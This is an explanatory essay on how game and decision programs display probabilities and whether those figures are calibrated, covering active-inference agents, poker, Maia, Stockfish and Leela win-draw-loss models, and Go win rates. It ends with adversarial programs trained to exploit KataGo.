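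The distance in the last step is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of q · ln(q / c) over all possible observations, where q is an observation's predicted probability and c is its preferred probability. The designer expresses goals through the preferred probabilities. Suppose these are 80 percent for "reward" and 20 percent for "no reward". A plan that is certain to bring the reward has a distance of ln(1 / 0.8), or 0.22, and no uncertainty, so its G is 0.22. A slot machine that pays out 80 percent of the time matches the preferred distribution, so its distance is zero, but the uncertainty about each pull raises its G to 0.50. A plain softmax of −G then gives the certain reward 57 percent and the slot machine 43 percent. These percentages are far from the chances of getting the reward, which are 100 and 80 percent.

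Heins's own example is more extreme. An agent in the middle of a three-by-three grid prefers the square to its right. The penalty is 0 for moving right and 36.84 for moving left, so the agent gives moving left a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. The left square's preferred probability is zero, which has no finite logarithm, so the code evidently substitutes a tiny number. The negative natural logarithm of 10⁻¹⁶ is 36.84, so the displayed probability is that substitute and doesn't measure how bad it is to move left.

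Planners of this kind usually compare whole sequences of actions. In pymdp's *T-Maze Demo*, a simulated rat can look for cheese in one of two arms, at the risk of a shock, or first visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. It has five places to go and plans two moves ahead, so it gives a probability to each of 25 sequences. In Genius, the VERSES software from the earlier slot-machine example, each of 16 sequences gets a probability, and these probabilities are called the "policy belief".

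The probability of the next action is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that begin with it. Suppose "play left, then left" is the most probable of the 16 sequences at 20 percent, and the other three that begin with playing left have 5 percent each. If the four sequences that begin with the hint have 12 percent each, the hint has a total of 48 percent and playing left has 35. The most probable sequence therefore doesn't begin with the most probable next action. By default, pymdp adds up these probabilities before it selects an action.

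VERSES's *Multi-armed bandit* tutorial follows such an agent through 15 rounds. A winning pull pays $5 and asking for a hint pays $2. At first the agent is most likely to ask for a hint. Once the hint has pointed to the left machine, the agent becomes most likely to play left, and it finishes with $45. The agent's model assumes that the better machine pays out 80 percent of the time, but the simulated machine pays out 70 percent, so its predictions of reward are 10 percentage points too high. This error doesn't affect whether its choice probabilities match its choices.

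The last ingredient is the *precision*, written γ, which multiplies G before the softmax. It is 1 divided by the temperature. Suppose three plans have G values of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.5:

| Precision | G = 2.0 | G = 2.1 | G = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| γ = 16 | 83% | 17% | 0.03% |

The agent has the same information and ranks the plans in the same order in both rows. Only a setting has changed, yet the choice looks almost open in the upper row and nearly settled in the lower row. The word "belief" makes this easy to miss because it suggests that 83 percent is how sure the agent is that the plan is best.

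The setting also varies between programs. pymdp's *Agent class* page, which documents the older version of the library, gives a default of γ = 16. The current version uses the same formula, and one of its tutorials sets γ to 1. (Both versions can also add a habit-like term for how likely each plan was beforehand.) VERSES describes a softmax of negative G without mentioning a precision, which would correspond to γ = 1 if taken literally. A percentage from any of these programs is hard to interpret unless the display also gives the precision.

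### When the percentages match the choices

If the agent draws its action at random from the displayed percentages, those percentages are automatically calibrated, because an option shown at 36 percent gets picked 36 percent of the time. This is true at any temperature or precision, even if the scores are nonsense. An agent that gives a terrible move 90 percent and plays it nine times in ten has perfectly calibrated choice probabilities.

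If the agent always takes the top option, the percentages fail the test. In the γ = 1 row above, it would always pick the plan shown at 40 percent and never the plan shown at 36 percent. In a reliability diagram of many decisions, the observed frequency is 100 percent for any option shown above 50 percent, whether at 51 or 95, because that option must be the top one. Below 50 percent, the observed frequency depends on how often options at that level are on top.

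According to *Diversifying AI* (2023), AlphaZero picks its first 30 moves in a training game at random, in proportion to their visit counts, and then switches to the most-visited move. In evaluation games it plays the most-visited move throughout. Textbook accounts such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describe this division as common practice, because random choices help a program explore while it learns but make it lose games in a match. Visit shares displayed as the probability of each move would therefore be calibrated for the opening of a training game but miscalibrated for every move of a match, even though the search computes them the same way.

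By default, the older pymdp agent also takes the top action, so its policy belief isn't a choice probability. If the user sets it to choose at random, a further precision parameter, also 16 by default, sharpens the probabilities before the draw. The agent picks at the displayed rates only if the user also sets this parameter to 1.

When an agent always takes the top option, it makes more sense to keep its percentages and label them as relative scores than to calibrate them. A designer could easily calibrate them by raising the precision until the display reads 100, 0 and 0, but viewers could then no longer see that the plans had similar scores, as they could from the uncalibrated 40, 36 and 24.

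This kind of calibration is easy to achieve, which also limits what we can learn from it. It is not evidence that the agent's moves are good. Some researchers use robots' action probabilities to predict success, but a choice probability needs separate testing before anyone uses it that way. Not every agent has a mechanism that guarantees calibration, either. A language model, for instance, may give probabilities for its choices and then choose at different rates.

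### Poker and the deliberate coin toss

In most of the examples so far, agents randomised to explore, and gave up some immediate reward by doing so. In games with hidden information, randomising can be part of playing well. Poker players have to bluff sometimes, because an opponent could safely fold against anyone who bets only with strong hands, but they can't bluff in a predictable pattern.

Consider the last round of betting in a two-player hand. The pot contains $100, and one player bets another $100. She holds either an unbeatable hand or nothing at all, and her opponent's hand is good enough to beat nothing. If he calls, he risks $100 to win $200, the pot plus her bet. Let b be the share of her bets that are bluffs. The average gain from calling is

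200b − 100(1 − b) = 300b − 100,

which is zero when b is one third. If she bluffed more often than that, he would gain by always calling, and if she bluffed less often, he would do best to always fold.

His own rate follows in the same way. A bluff wins the $100 pot if he folds and loses $100 if he calls, so it breaks even when he calls half the time. If he called only 40 percent of the time, each bluff would gain her $20 on average, and she would bluff with every worthless hand. If he called 60 percent of the time, she would never bluff and would still get paid on her strong hands. The pair of strategies in which she bluffs with a third of her bets and he calls half of them is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. (This assumes she has worthless hands often enough to supply the bluffs.)

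A program playing his side would show "call 50 percent, fold 50 percent", meaning it has calculated that it should choose between the two at random, with equal probability. The 50 percent is not the chance of winning after a call, which is one in three. It also doesn't reflect uncertainty about which option is better, because calling and folding both have an expected value of exactly zero. More computing time wouldn't change the percentages, since they are already exact.

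The percentages also depend on the size of the bet, not on any special feature of the cards. If she bets $50 into the same pot, her equilibrium share of bluffs falls to a quarter, and he should call two thirds of the time. His chance of winning when he calls falls from 33 to 25 percent while his calling rate rises from 50 to 67 percent, so a viewer who reads the calling rate as confidence in the hand would be wrong even about whether his chances had risen or fallen.

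Pluribus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm that beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2019, is the best-known example of an agent that mixes its actions in this way. Calibration affects such an agent's results, because an opponent could exploit a program that meant to call half the time but called 60 percent of the time. The calculation above explains why the program calls 50 percent of the time, and nothing beyond that displayed rate explains why it called in this hand and folded in the last one.

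### Predicting what people will play

A choice probability becomes a prediction when somebody else makes the choice. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a program built to predict the move a player actually made in any position from a chess game between two people. Maia consists of nine neural networks, each trained on the games of players in a different band of ratings, which measure playing strength. The bands run from 1100 to 1900. When Maia gives a knight move 30 percent, it predicts that about 30 percent of players at that level would play it. Whether this is true depends on what those players do, so the program can't make it true by drawing its own moves at random.

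Maia's successors combine the skill levels in one model. Maia-2 takes the position and both players' ratings as inputs (*Playing Dumb*, 2026), so a user can hold the position fixed and see how the percentages change from beginners to strong amateurs. Maia-3, described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), also uses the seven previous positions. *Matilda* (2026) calls it the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. For Go, *Matilda* uses a comparable network from the KataGo project, which takes into account the players' ranks and the date of the game, according to *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025).

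The usual measure of success is how often the model's top move matches the person's. Monroe and colleagues tested several models on 884,049 positions from fast online games. Maia matched 51.6 percent of the moves, Maia-2 52.0 percent and Maia-3 57.1 percent. The previous best model, Allie, matched 55.9 percent. These figures don't measure calibration, because Maia-3 could assign a probability of 99 percent to every top move and still match only 57.1 percent of them. If it is calibrated, the probabilities it assigns to its top moves should average about 57 percent over these positions.

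*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), which adapted Maia to individual players, provides direct evidence on calibration. It plots how often the model's top move matched the player's against the probability the model gave that move, for the personalised models and for the version of Maia trained on players rated around 1900. It concludes that all of them are "good at predicting their own accuracy". This is encouraging, but the plot covers only the top move in each position, so it doesn't show whether moves given 5 percent are played 5 percent of the time. Many of the mistakes a chess teacher would like to anticipate are in that range.

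The same paper reports *perplexity*, which does depend on the probabilities. It is e raised to the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the move the person actually played. Lower is better, and 1 is perfect. Outside the opening, Maia had a perplexity of 2.15 and the personalised models 1.95, so they gave the move played a typical probability (a geometric mean) of about 47 and 51 percent respectively. The average of −ln(p) is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), a later study of individual players, also reports perplexity, on the grounds that accuracy can hide larger improvements in prediction quality.

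*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), the paper on the chess program Allie, uses "calibration" in a different sense. Its "skill calibration error" is the gap between the program's playing strength and that of the people it is supposed to imitate. Adding search reduced the average gap from 127 to 49 rating points. That helps people who want an evenly matched opponent, but it doesn't show whether moves to which the program assigns a 30 percent probability occur 30 percent of the time.

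A prediction of human moves can also be right on average but wrong in recognisable situations. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) describes a model that uses the last 20 moves and the time left on the clock. The history raised accuracy by 5.24 percentage points over a model given only the position, and the clock added another 2.38. So people's choices depend on more than the position. Suppose that a certain blunder is made by 10 percent of players with plenty of time and 40 percent of players who are nearly out of time. If the two groups are equally common, a model without the clock should give the blunder 25 percent, which is calibrated over all players but 15 points off for each group. Monroe and colleagues' test set leaves out moves made after a player has dropped below 30 seconds, so their results don't cover the most hurried play.

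When such a model plays games itself, it can either draw its moves from the percentages or always play the most likely one. Suppose 60 percent of players at some level find the right move, 25 percent make one mistake and 15 percent another. A model that draws from these percentages errs 40 percent of the time, as the players do, while one that always plays the top move never errs in this position and so no longer imitates them faithfully.

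### Whether an agent can predict its own choice

Philosophers have long disputed whether a person can assign probabilities to the options she is still deciding between. In *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977), Wolfgang Spohn argued that a model of decision making should contain no such probabilities. Isaac Levi defended a similar view, known by the phrase "deliberation crowds out prediction". Neither denies that a person can predict other people's choices or her own later ones.

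One of their arguments is about betting. On a common view, a person's probability for an event is the most she would pay for a bet on it, as a share of the payout. If she would pay up to $70 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, her probability of rain is 70 percent. Suppose she values option A $10 more than option B, and someone offers her a ticket that pays $100 if she chooses B. Buying the ticket and then choosing B is worthwhile at any price below $90, which suggests a 90 percent probability of B. If the ticket pays $10,000 instead, it is worth buying at any price below $9,990, which suggests 99.9 percent. The price depends on the size of the prize and on how much she prefers A, so it doesn't measure how likely she thought B was before the offer.

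They also argue that an agent's probabilities for her own options would be useless. To decide between A and B, she needs to know how good each would be if she chose it, and her chance of choosing A doesn't make either option better or worse. Levi adds that if she is certain she will choose rationally, she must give every irrational option a probability of zero. From her own point of view, those options are then no longer open to her, so the advice to avoid them rules nothing out.

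Wlodek Rabinowicz examines these arguments in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) and finds them unconvincing. In *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions* (2002), James Joyce replies to Levi that the betting argument relies on a flawed account of how to measure belief. The ticket example gives Joyce some support, because the offer changes what she will do, and a measurement that changes what it measures doesn't prove that there was nothing to measure. Joyce accepts that beliefs about one's own acts don't help justify a choice, but he thinks they are part of how a decision comes about. He also thinks they are self-fulfilling, since her belief that she will do A helps bring A about. Alan Hájek reviews the main arguments in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) and concludes that it is rational to assign probabilities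 to one's options while deliberating.

Of the three arguments, the uselessness argument best explains what should justify a choice, and the softmax agent fits it well. The agent estimates how good each option is and then calculates its 55 percent for A from those estimates, so the percentage doesn't affect them. The poker program fits the argument too, because it chooses the coin toss, and the 50 percent is a property of the coin.

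AlphaZero is a harder case because its forecast of its own choice is useful while it is still choosing. Its network predicts how the search will distribute its visits, and the search uses that prediction to decide which moves to examine. Without it, the program would waste much of its search on hopeless moves. This is consistent with Spohn's claim, which is about what makes an option worth choosing. The table of visit shares illustrates his worry. After 800 simulations, the program played B even though it estimated that A was better, only because its network had predicted that it would choose B.

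## Win probabilities in chess programs

Chess programs usually display a score in pawns, but some can also show outcome probabilities, which their developers can calibrate with millions of finished games. Two of the strongest programs, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, are free and open-source, and both can show the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Stockfish uses a fitted curve to convert the score from its search into these probabilities, while Leela Chess Zero has a neural network that outputs them directly.

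### How Stockfish converts a score

Stockfish looks ahead assuming that each side will play its best moves. A neural network scores the positions where the search stops, and each move gets the score of the best play that follows it. Programs traditionally gave this score in pawns, or in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), so +1.00 meant an advantage worth about one extra pawn. A neural network's raw scores have no such fixed unit.

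To turn a raw score v into probabilities, Stockfish uses the same S-shaped logistic function as Watson did:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp((a − v) / b))

P(loss) = 1 / (1 + exp((a + v) / b))

P(draw) = 1 − P(win) − P(loss).

Here a is the score at which the program wins half its games, and b sets how gradually the chance of winning rises around that point. Both depend on how much material is left, counting 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The full set of pieces adds up to 78 points. If m is the current total divided by 58, the latest version of the curve has

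a = −142.7m³ + 372.4m² − 340.7m + 415.2

b = 5.9m³ + 15.6m² − 30.6m + 69.6.

With 58 points on the board, m is 1, so a is about 304 and b is about 60.6. A raw score of 304 then means a 50 percent chance of winning. The same score means a 57 percent chance with all the pieces on the board and 35 percent with 17 points left.

Stockfish divides v by a before showing the score, so +1.00 on the screen means a 50 percent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. The Stockfish team announced this convention with version 15.1, in December 2022. According to Stockfish's documentation, each side had 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move in the underlying games. At +1.00, the formula puts the chance of losing at about 1 in 23,000, so nearly all the games that aren't won are drawn. At 0.00, it puts the chance of a draw at 98.7 percent.

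lynx-chess' *WDL model*, a copy of the Stockfish project's scripts, counts how often each combination of result, move number, material and score occurs in the recorded games. In its example, 668,132 positions come from drawn games at move 1 with 78 points of material and a score of 0.35. The scripts then look for the values of a and b that best fit the counts.

### The refit of September 2026

The developers have to keep updating the curve so that +1.00 keeps its meaning. They introduced the convention because, on the old scale, the score at which Stockfish won half its games against itself had risen from 113 centipawns in June 2020 to 167 in July 2022. *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), from Next Chess Move, a website that tests development versions of Stockfish, reprints the developers' note explaining this.

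According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), the developers refitted the curve on 1 September 2026 to 109,147,283 positions from 2,046,412 games. The normalising constant, the value of a at 58 points of material, fell from 385 to 304, so a position that showed about 0.78 before the change shows about 1.00 after it.

Each refit also tests the previous curve on new games, and this time the old curve was far off. It gave a raw score of 385, displayed as +1.00, a 50 percent chance of winning, while the new curve gives the same score about 79 percent. The previous refit, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026), had only raised the constant from 377 to 385. If b was then about 70, the error was small, since positions shown at 50 percent were actually won about 47 percent of the time.

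A new neural network probably caused the large change. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) records that the developers installed one on 19 August, and the games used in the refit begin with a version dated less than half an hour later. Smaller shifts have followed network changes before. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240121-1145* (2024) reports that scores drifted upwards after the developers added a second network, and the constant rose from 328 to 345.

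A stronger program would need a new curve even if the raw scores stayed on the same scale. It turns more of its advantages into wins, but its opponent in these games is just as strong and defends better, so the win rate at a given score could rise or fall. According to Stockfish's documentation, the draw rate at 0.00 should approach 100 percent as programs improve.

The curve could also depend on which openings the test games use. Programs this strong draw nearly every game they play against each other from a balanced opening, so the refit used openings that already favour one side, and only about half of its positions come from drawn games. A position that reaches +1.00 from a lopsided opening may be easier or harder to win than one that reaches it after a mistake in a level game, but the formula gives both the same probability if the material is equal.

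The developers added the new curve to Stockfish's development version on 1 September. They released Stockfish 19 on 5 September (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802*, 2026). The release announcement doesn't mention the curve, but the release almost certainly includes it. The change affects only the scores and probabilities that Stockfish displays, not its choice of moves.

### Leela's three outputs

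Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, originally estimated only an expected score, counting a draw as half a win. As Lc0's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains, every network since July 2019 has estimated the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately. Lc0's developers train the network on the results of games that Lc0 plays against itself, so they don't need to fit a separate curve afterwards.

The post uses two drawn games from a computer championship to show why the split is useful. In one, Stockfish showed 0.0 from move 22 on, but Leela gave both sides solid winning chances and kept the probability of a draw below 50 percent until move 50. In the other, Leela expected a draw almost from the start. An expected score of 50 percent would fit both games, though only the first looked as if either side could win. The examples don't show that Leela's probabilities were calibrated, since that would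 take many games in which it gave a draw less than 50 percent.

A sample of Leela's output in the same post gives a 39.5 percent chance of a win, 32.4 percent of a draw and 28.1 percent of a loss. The expected score is 39.5 + 32.4 / 2, or 55.7 percent. At that expected score, Stockfish's current formula gives about an 11 percent chance of a win and almost no chance of a loss, with draws making up the rest. The two programs could therefore give the same expected score but very different chances of a draw.

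One reason for the difference is that Leela's training games, unlike match games, include random moves to make the program explore, as AlphaZero's did. Some of those moves are blunders that decide the game. A network can be perfectly calibrated for such games and still predict too few draws in a match. Lc0 (2023) lists several attempts to make the probabilities more realistic, including changing how random the training games are and correcting for the deliberate blunders.

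The probabilities also differ from one Leela network to another. Lc0's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) gives the usual draw estimates at default settings, ranging from 43 percent for one older network to 65 percent for some recent ones. At most one of these estimates can be right for the same position and players.

Since version 0.30, users can have Leela adjust its probabilities to the players. They enter the network's default draw rate and the players' ratings on Elo, the standard scale of playing strength, and the program changes the likelihood of a draw and favours the stronger player. Leela also adopted Stockfish's convention that +1.00 means a 50 percent chance of winning. The 2023 post warns that the adjustment doesn't weaken the search, so Leela still finds tactics that the players would miss. For example, if a position is winning only because of a ten-move combination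 that no club player would see, Leela will count it as winning even when the user has entered two club players' ratings. The post recommends settings for several uses but reports no test of whether the adjusted probabilities match results.

### The same score for different players

Lichess, a free chess website, analyses its users' games with Stockfish and converts the scores using a different formula:

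Win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)).

Lichess based its Win% formula on games between players rated about 2300 on the site. The formula gives 50 percent at 0 centipawns, where the two sides are level. Since some games are drawn, each side's chance of winning there must be below 50 percent, so Win% is an expected score despite its name. *Exploring the python-chess module*, a post by a Lichess user, also notes this.

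At an evaluation of +1.00, the exponent is −0.368 and the result is 100 / (1 + 0.692), or about 59 percent. For the same evaluation, Stockfish's own model gives a 50 percent chance of winning and an almost 50 percent chance of a draw, so the expected score is about 75 percent, which is 16 points higher.

In *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, the Lichess user jk_182 checked the website's formula against the results of grandmasters, the highest-ranked human players. From about 4,500 recent tournament games, jk_182 kept those in which one player was rated above 2500 and the two ratings were less than 50 points apart. The grandmasters turned advantages into points more often than the formula predicted. The same type of curve fitted their results best with a coefficient of 0.007545 instead of 0.00368208, which raises the expected score at an evaluation of +1.00 to 68 percent.

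| Displayed score | Stockfish against itself (58 points of material) | Grandmasters, fitted curve | Lichess formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.50 | 54% | 59% | 55% |
| +1.00 | 75% | 68% | 59% |
| +2.00 | 99.7% | 82% | 68% |
| +3.00 | nearly 100% | 91% | 75% |

With a small advantage, the grandmasters score better than Stockfish does against itself, probably because their opponents make mistakes that Stockfish wouldn't. With a large advantage, they score worse because they sometimes fail to win a winning position. The 91 percent in the bottom row is also too high, as jk_182 found that the curve overestimates grandmasters' results from about +3 upwards. In that range, a curve based on the arctangent function, which levels off more slowly, was closer to the results but slightly underestimated them.

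By contrast, another amateur analysis, *Lichess Win Predictions*, used just over 1,000 professional games and found a coefficient of 0.0030087. This gives a flatter curve than the Lichess formula, with an expected score of only 57 percent at +1.00. The two analyses may have selected games or treated draws differently. The grandmaster result is more plausible, since its players were closely matched and stronger players should convert more of their advantages, but the exact figure of 68 percent is uncertain.

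The columns in the table are comparable only if a centipawn means the same thing in each, and Stockfish's centipawn scale has changed between versions. A user asked about the meaning of centipawns in the Lichess forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* and was told that Stockfish produces them in both cases, and that only their meaning for humans and for Stockfish differs. This is right for any single version of Stockfish. But suppose Lichess fitted its formula to scores from July 2022, when a 50 percent chance of winning corresponded to 167 centipawns. A position that shows +1.00 today might have shown about +1.67 then, and the formula would have given it 65 percent. That would close more than a third of the gap between 59 and 75 percent.

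Both displays can be right despite the rest of the gap, because Stockfish's 75 percent can be calibrated for its games against itself and the 59 percent for strong amateurs on Lichess. Either number may be wrong for other players, such as two beginners or a grandmaster who is short of time, so a viewer who takes it as her own chance of winning may be badly misled.

### What an average over all positions can hide

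Calibration can also fail for particular kinds of position, even with the right players. Stockfish's formula uses only the score and the material, so it gives the same probabilities to any two positions that match on both. A common example of this failure is a blocked position, where the pawns are locked together and the side that is ahead can't break through. The program may give that side a high score for an extra pawn or more space, although the game will probably be a draw.

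Suppose one in ten positions shown at +1.00 is blocked, and the program wins 5 percent of these and 55 percent of the others. The overall win rate is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 55 = 50 percent, as displayed. The point would lie on the diagonal of a reliability diagram, even though the display is 45 percentage points too high for blocked positions. More games wouldn't reveal the problem, because the average would stay at 50 percent. The tester would have to identify the blocked positions by a rule that doesn't depend on the result, such as the number of pawns that can't move, and plot them separately.

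In 2020, an early version of the model had an obvious fault of this kind because its formula used the score and the move number but not the material. Users in the forum thread *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output* found that it gave a chance of winning even with only the two kings on the board, when neither side can win. The chance was 10.5 percent if the position was entered as move 1 and 3.2 percent if it was entered as move 70. Such positions are a tiny part of the data, so they barely affected the fit.

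Using material instead of the move number improves this a lot, but the current fit leaves out positions with fewer than 17 points of material. Next Chess Move's *Tweak and update the WDL model* explains that including them made the curve less accurate when more material was left. An ending with a rook and three pawns on each side has 16 points, so it falls outside the data, and the formula treats it as if it had 17. The formula gives each side a winning chance of about 0.4 percent even when only the two kings are left.

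The data also provide little evidence about the moves that Stockfish considers but doesn't play, because the recorded scores belong to the moves it chose, which are the ones it scored highest. If the highest score tends to be an overestimate, as the optimizer's curse predicts, the fitted curve already allows for that, because it matches those scores to real results. The scores of second and third choices weren't selected in the same way, so the curve may be inaccurate for them. Stockfish's documentation also recommends displaying only one move, because analysing the others takes computing time away from finding the best one.

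## Win probabilities tested in Go and Dota 2

As in Leela Chess Zero, the neural network in Go programs modelled on AlphaZero learns to estimate the chance of winning directly from games the program plays against itself. These programs therefore don't need a fitted curve like Stockfish's. The percentage beside a move, usually called its *win rate*, combines many of the network's estimates.

### How a Go program computes a win rate

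KataGo's network, like AlphaZero's, learns from finished self-play games, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022). Each position is labelled 1 if the player in question went on to win and 0 if not. If a player wins from a certain kind of position two thirds of the time, two thirds of the labels are 1 and the rest are 0. Whether training uses squared or logarithmic error, the average error is smallest when the network's estimate equals the true win rate, here two thirds, because both are proper scoring rules.

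So training pushes the estimate towards the true win rate, but may not reach it. After the opening, the same position rarely comes up twice, so the network has to generalise from similar ones, and in Go one stone in a different place can reverse the result. In *On the accuracy of winrates*, a discussion that Bill Spight started on a Go forum in August 2018, the user dfan adds that the win rate being estimated keeps changing during training. The training games are played by the network combined with search, which plays better than the network alone, and both keep improving.

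At each move, the search looks at many continuations and averages their estimates. This average can lag behind the search's latest findings, as moha, another user in the discussion, explains. Suppose move A shows a 70 percent chance of winning after 3,000 simulations and move B shows 65. The search then finds a reply to A that cuts its true chance to 30 percent. Even if every later simulation of A returns 30, A needs about 430 more simulations to fall below B and about 21,000 to reach 35 percent. In practice the search would switch to B well before A reached 35, leaving A's number too high. The display doesn't show which estimates are still changing, so moha suggested marking those moves with small arrows.

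### Whether a win rate is the rate of anything

Spight opened the discussion by claiming that win rates are "not actually win rates of anything known". He argued that a 60 percent win rate for White doesn't mean that White would win about 6,000 of 10,000 games played from that position under known conditions. dfan replied that the number means the fraction of games that the program would win against itself from that position, because the network learns to predict this. Spight called this a plausible theory that still needed testing.

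dfan later clarified that he wasn't claiming that a program showing 62.4 percent would really win 624 games out of 1,000. That removes most of the disagreement, since dfan was describing what training aims at and Spight was asking whether the program achieves it. moha proposed a way to find out. Take the last few million games that Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, had played against itself, group the positions by displayed percentage and stage of the game, and count the wins in each group. This would be a reliability diagram, though only for games between copies of Leela Zero.

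Another user, Tryss, thought the exact numbers hardly mattered, because players can still see which of two moves is better as long as the displayed probability rises whenever the true chance does. Spight answered that people also use the size of the difference to judge whether a move was a mistake and how bad it was. He was right that a correct order isn't enough for this. If a program shows 95 percent when the true chance is 70, a small slip in the opening looks like a serious mistake.

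Differences of a few points may also depend on how long the program searched. A user called Jan van Rongen had a Leela Zero network analyse a game between top professionals and compared each move played with the program's own choice. With 1,600 simulations per move, Black's moves looked on average 3.24 percentage points worse than the program's choices. The gap fell to 0.40 points with 51,200 simulations and 0.38 with a million.

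That experiment measures whether the numbers are stable, not whether they are correct. Spight similarly compared two analyses of one game, one using 100,000 simulations and the other 200,000. If the differences between them had been random from move to move, their sign should have changed about 68 times, but it changed only 50 times. An estimate that was too high at one move therefore tended to be too high at the next, which is another reason not to count the positions in a game as independent evidence.

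### Replays with ELF and Leela Zero

A few people tested the win probabilities directly by having a program play many games against itself from one position. Uberdude found their results in a GitHub thread and reported them in the forum discussion. The positions came from human games in which ELF OpenGo, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero, had given one side almost no chance of winning after a standard opening sequence.

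| ELF's estimate | Leela Zero's estimate | Games | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | not reported | 50 | 22% |
| 1% | 25% | 170 | 22% |

The 22 percent win rate in the first position represents 11 wins, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 13 to 35 percent. If the true chance had been 4 percent, 11 or more wins would happen less than once in 200,000 such matches. This assumes the games were independent. If the program varied its moves very little, many games would have been nearly identical, and the evidence would be weaker. The interval for the second position is about 16 to 29 percent, which includes Leela Zero's estimate but not ELF's.

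These matches may not have been a fair test of ELF's numbers. Spight objected that a weaker program should win closer to half its games from a bad position, so Leela Zero's games couldn't test ELF's predictions. Uberdude replied that the testers had used ELF's network but ran it in Leela Zero's search program because ELF's own was very hard to install. His posts don't make clear which network played the 170 games. If it was Leela Zero's, those games confirm Leela Zero's 25 percent but are little evidence about ELF's 1 percent. The 50 games used only 1,600 simulations per move, and ELF might have turned its advantage into a win more often with a longer search.

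The choice of positions also matters, because people picked them for ELF's extreme-looking estimates. Spight noted that such positions tend to turn out less extreme than estimated. ELF could be calibrated across all the positions it gives 4 percent and still be 18 points too low on one that somebody picked because the estimate looked wrong. Spight still found the size of the gap "quite shocking".

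moha questioned whether self-play results were the right comparison at all. ELF's number might be closer to the probability that a perfect player would win, and self-play results depend on how much randomness the program uses in choosing its moves. But as moha admitted, nobody had trained these programs to predict perfect play. ELF learned from the results of its own games, so those are the fairest standard for its numbers.

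### KataGo against an exact solver

The result of perfect play is known for some Go positions. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) compared KataGo with a program that solves certain endgame puzzles exactly. In these puzzles, most of the board is settled and the remaining fights don't affect each other, so the program can analyse each fight separately and combine the results, even when the full solution is more than 60 moves long.

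The original 22 puzzles come from a book on the mathematics of Go. In each, White moves first and can win by half a point, but only by making no mistakes. KataGo's strong network found a correct move in 58 percent of the puzzles without search and in 74 percent with 100 simulations. Husna and Müller also built two larger sets, one by following perfect play from nine of the puzzles and the other from simplified versions of a tenth. They had KataGo play matches against the solver from these positions, with 500 simulations per move. KataGo kept the win in 90.8 percent of the games from the first set and in all the games from the second.

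The 90.8 percent measures playing strength. Checking calibration requires comparing the displayed win rates with the solver's answers, which Husna and Müller do for two puzzles that KataGo got wrong. One puzzle has a single winning move, so that move's true value is 100 percent and every other move's is 0. KataGo's win rates for all the moves it considered stayed below 40 percent, and after 25,600 simulations almost all further search went to a losing move. The other puzzle has four winning moves. KataGo found one of them with a small search but switched to a losing move in a longer search. The win rates of the losing moves stayed high throughout, so they didn't distinguish winning moves from losing ones.

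Self-play might never have exposed the first error. If both copies of KataGo overlook the winning move, White will usually lose the replays, and a low predicted win rate for White will look accurate. The solver exposes errors that both players share, and it gives an answer for every move, including those KataGo would never play. Its answers have no sampling error and don't depend on who plays out the rest of the game.

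With such answers, one could compute a Brier score for every displayed probability. Husna and Müller leave doing this systematically to future work, and suggest measuring win-rate errors separately for winning and losing moves. Two puzzles chosen because KataGo failed on them can't show how often its numbers are wrong. The method also works only for positions the solver can handle, which are rare in real games. A program could be badly calibrated on those positions even if it is well calibrated on ordinary endgames.

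### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

The largest documented errors in KataGo's win rates come from games against programs trained to exploit it. Wang and colleagues trained these programs, called *adversaries*, through repeated games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversaries could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but otherwise they could only play legal moves. They lost even to human amateurs.

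The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game ends when both players pass in succession, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo won three, or 1.2 percent. Yet after KataGo's last move in each of the 250 games, its network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 percent. These predictions have a Brier score of about 0.98, where 1 is the worst possible. The adversary's network estimated the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6 percent, very close to the actual 98.8 percent, so a network trained on such games could predict the result.

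This failure is partly due to the scoring rules. Under the computer Go rules that KataGo used, a player can lose a whole territory because of a few stray enemy stones, which two human players would normally agree to remove. So Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained a second adversary against this version.

The second adversary wins by ordinary capture. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and takes it. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Against the original KataGo, without the passing rule, it did as follows:

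| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million, each move takes more than an hour even on powerful home computers.

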